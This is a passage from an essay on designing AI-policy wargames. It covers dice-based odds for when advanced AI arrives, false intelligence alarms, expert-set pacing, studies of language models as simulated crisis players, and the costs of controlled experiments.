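Let *h* be the chance that the AI arrives in any one turn, if it hasn't already. The chance that it stays away for a whole turn is 1 − *h*, and the chance that it stays away for *n* turns in a row is (1 − *h*)^*n*. So

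P(arrival by turn *n*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

If the AI has a 5% chance of arriving on each turn of a six-turn game, the chance that it arrives at all is 26% (1 − 0.95^6). At 15% per turn, the chance is 62% (1 − 0.85^6). Players could see the same opening turns in both games, even though the AI is unlikely to arrive in the first and likely to arrive in the second.

Designers can derive *h* from published forecasts. If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AI arrives within *m* turns, a constant chance per turn must satisfy (1 − *h*)^*m* = 0.5, so *h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*m*). In a game that starts in mid-2026 and has six-month turns, Kokotajlo's April 2026 median for an automated coder (mid-2028) is four turns away, and Lifland's (mid-2030) is eight.

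| Forecast | Chance per turn | Chance of arrival within six turns | Convenient die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of mid-2028 | 16% | 65% | Six-sided, arrives on a one |
| Median of mid-2030 | 8% | 41% | Twelve-sided, arrives on a one |

A game can include both forecasts. Before play, the facilitator can secretly toss a coin to decide which die to use for the whole session. Players know both forecasts but not the result of the toss. If the AI hasn't arrived after four turns, they have some reason to favour the slower forecast. The chance of waiting that long was 50% under the faster forecast and about 71% under the slower one, so the probability that the slower die is in use rises from 50% to 59%. That is a small change after two simulated years, and players who rule out the faster forecast at that point are overreacting.

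A constant *h* makes the first turn the most likely time for the AI to arrive, which few forecasters believe. The organiser can instead use a different chance for each turn. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of the first year and 40% by the end of the second, a game with one-year turns would use 10% in turn one. In turn two, it would use (40% − 10%) ÷ 90%, or 33%, because the second roll happens only in the 90% of games where the AI hasn't arrived yet.

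Players can also change the odds. A large investment might raise a country's chance of success each turn from 8% to 12%, and a blockade of chip factories might lower it. Designers should print the size of these effects beside the rules so that readers can dispute them. They can also roll separately for military use, so that an army may not have a working system until several turns after the AI arrives.

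### Secret rolls, false alarms and stalls

If the facilitator rolls in public, everyone knows the moment a rival gets the AI. Secret rolls are more realistic and make intelligence gathering matter. For example, the facilitator could tell players each turn whether their spies have found signs of a breakthrough, with the reports having a known error rate.

Suppose the spies report a breakthrough 80% of the time when there has been one and 20% of the time when there hasn't. On the first turn, with a 15% chance of arrival, the probability that an alarming report is true is

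(0.15 × 0.8) ÷ (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.29, or about 41%.

If the chance of arrival is 5%, the same report is true only about 17% of the time. How much players should trust their intelligence therefore depends on how fast they think capability is advancing. Suppose they could sabotage the rival's laboratory and were certain to succeed. If the report is 41% likely to be true, sabotage makes sense when leaving a real breakthrough alone would be more than 1.4 times as bad as attacking a laboratory that hasn't made one. At 17%, leaving it alone would have to be nearly five times as bad.

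Players rarely face that choice when the script guarantees that the danger is real. In Cyber Surprise, the Chinese system exists and works, so players who act early are never wrong about the technology. In a game with false alarms, some teams will attack a rival over a threat that doesn't exist. Others will use their turn to seek a second source of information, or choose measures they can reverse. Officials who have rehearsed only with true alarms have not practiced responding to warnings that might be false.

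Stalled progress is just as useful. A government that takes emergency powers in the first turn may find, three turns later, that AI has barely improved. It then has to decide whether to renew those powers, keep paying for a crash programme, or admit that it moved too soon. Players don't know whether the stall is temporary or lasting. A prepared scenario labelled "AI Stall", like the one in CIGI's workshop, can't pose this problem because players know from the label that the stall will last.

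Dice make an experiment noisier. Lakkaraju and Reddie say that SIGNAL leaves few actions to chance so that the researchers keep more control. An organiser who wants both uncertainty and a fair comparison can draw the random results in advance and use the same ones for matching groups. For example, the sixth group with cautious rules and the sixth group with permissive rules would both see the AI arrive in turn four, after a false alarm in turn two. The players still wouldn't know what was coming, but the dice couldn't explain a difference between the two sets of groups.

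### Letting participants set the pace

Rolling dice gives a number for the pace of AI progress, but a game can also bring out why people disagree about it. The facilitator could ask two experts with opposing views how much AI will improve in the next turn, instead of following a script.

One expert might say that research will go ten times as fast because AI agents now write all the code, while another says twice as fast because experiments still have to wait for computers. The facilitator could use a figure between the two, or toss a coin to decide whose estimate to use for that turn. The experts should write down their estimates and reasons before they hear each other's, so that the more confident speaker doesn't influence the other.

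Over six turns, the notes would show which events changed the experts' minds. If the players blockade Taiwan, both experts must say how many months it delays the leading company. A survey could include the same question, but its writers would have to anticipate the blockade, and the experts wouldn't have to work from their answer in the next turn. An analyst could then sort the experts' reasons into those people can check today, such as how long AI experiments take, and those they can't check yet.

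The teams shouldn't have the final say on pace, because they have a stake in it. The person playing a leading AI company will tend to argue that the next breakthrough is close, and a government that has just imposed a pause will want to hear that the pause worked. This bias is itself interesting, so the organiser could record the teams' estimates but use the independent experts' figures.

METR's game comes close to this approach, since its players estimated how much faster they could work with AI of a stated ability. Kwa hopes to run it monthly with different METR teams and has suggested a version with 50-hour AIs, which would add a second level of capability. Comparing several teams would help show whether the bottlenecks the players found are typical of METR or particular to research. If the same people played both the 50-hour and 200-hour versions, half should start with the weaker AI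 and half with the stronger, because players will learn from the first game.

The resulting pace is only the experts' opinion, and two people chosen because they disagree don't represent the field. But a reader can see whose opinion it is and why they hold it, which is rarely possible with a script in which superintelligence arrives in nine months.

### Language models as players

A language model can play a crisis game hundreds of times in an afternoon, which would remove the shortage of players if models behaved enough like people.

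Lamparth and colleagues tested this by having three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) simulate teams in their Taiwan crisis. Each model played 80 games in each configuration, using descriptions of players whose backgrounds matched those of the real participants. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The newer models were therefore no closer to people on this measure, but the measure gives every action equal weight, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels.

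The discussions were even less human. Simulated players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when told to argue. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did. An organiser couldn't have used these models to learn whether diplomats and generals respond differently to fast AI progress.

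The models did better at reproducing the effects of the experiment. Like the human teams, all three responded to China's attitude but not to the weapon's accuracy, although GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. This is encouraging because the aim of a study of pace is to find out whether a change in the AI changes the decision, and some error in how often players choose each option is tolerable. Still, much of the agreement comes from factors that affected neither people nor models, and a lack of effect is easy to match.

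These models were already old by 2026, and newer work has produced conflicting results about how aggressive such players are. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. League and Dawson expected escalation because Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulations, but the models avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

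In that small test, a new objective had a larger effect than a new weapon. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to have found the cause. Their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Still, anyone who uses models to study the pace of AI capability should keep the stated objectives the same at every pace. Otherwise, the study may measure the effect of the objectives instead.

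Other findings also suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame with two simple, non-technical changes. In a Taiwan Strait simulation described in *Artificial Instinct*, from George Mason University's National Security Institute, the humans kept raising the stakes while the AI played defensively. In November 2025, the same institute had an AI play Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis. According to its report, *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the AI made coherent moves that put real pressure on the players but was weak at modelling leaders' psychology, strategic culture and friction between institutions. The last weakness matters for pace because friction between institutions is much of what makes governments slow.

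As with AI umpires, running a model more often doesn't remove such errors. If officials would choose sabotage 30% of the time and a model chooses it 60% of the time, 1,000 runs will produce an estimate of 60%, give or take three percentage points. League and Dawson recommend comparing different models, versions and prompts, and checking them against something else, such as human play. They also warn that models may repeat history instead of reasoning. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on many accounts of fast AI takeoff might reproduce that story in the same way.

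Models also have to follow the rules of the game. *From Strategy to Code*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes tests in which AI produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. It followed the rules much better when given them in a structured format. The AI umpires discussed earlier would need testing for the same kinds of errors.

The best use for model players at present is to plan the human sessions. An organiser could have models play one scenario with arrival dates from six months to ten years away and look for the date at which their advice changes. If the model switches from treaties to sabotage at around 18 months, the human groups could play at one year and at three. If people switch at a different point, the organiser will have used some computing time but learned how the model's advice differs from theirs.

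### What these designs cost

A comparison with 48 groups of 12 takes more than 1,100 hours of participants' time if each session lasts two hours, and many officials can't spare even one afternoon. Using students or members of the public would help, but it isn't clear when they are good substitutes. In SIGNAL, games with more highly educated or expert players differed little from the others in how often anyone used nuclear weapons. But SIGNAL is abstract, so knowing how a ministry works is of little use to players. In an AGI exercise, that knowledge may be the main reason to invite officials. An organiser could run most groups with students and a smaller number with officials, then check whether pace shifts both students' and officials' choices in the same direction.

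Controlled games also produce less detailed stories. Schneider and colleagues' game had no opponent or umpire, and a team's choices in the first scenario had no effect on the second. This made teams easy to compare, but no team had to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Players' choices in SIGNAL do have consequences, and the online version takes only 60 to 90 minutes, but players move cards around a map of invented countries. Fixed menus also limit surprises, because a team can't choose a kind of treaty that the designers didn't list.

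Organisers can recover some of this by starting with a few open sessions, in which players invent options, argue about the AI and find holes in the script. The organisers then write the best ideas into a fixed menu and run the experiment with new players. A blank line at the bottom of the form would also help. Schneider and colleagues let teams describe their plans in their own words, and so discovered how many had invented a cyber weapon for themselves.

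Most of these kinds of experiments are rare even outside AI. League and Dawson write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed didn't adequately measure statistical significance, account for errors and biases, or run enough control games. They accept that limited resources are a large part of the reason.

A drawback of random arrival is that some games end before AGI appears. With a 5% chance per turn, about 74% of six-turn games end without it, and with a 15% chance, about 38% do. An organiser who wants to watch 24 groups respond to its arrival should expect to run about 91 sessions at the 5% rate, or about 39 at the 15% rate. About 67 of those 91 sessions would not include AGI, and few sponsors would pay for them.

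Games in which the AI never arrives still show which precautions players are willing to maintain without it. An organiser can make these games more useful by asking each team, before the last roll, to write down what it would do if the AI arrived that turn. Teams then plan a response to the crisis in every session, while still unsure whether it will come.
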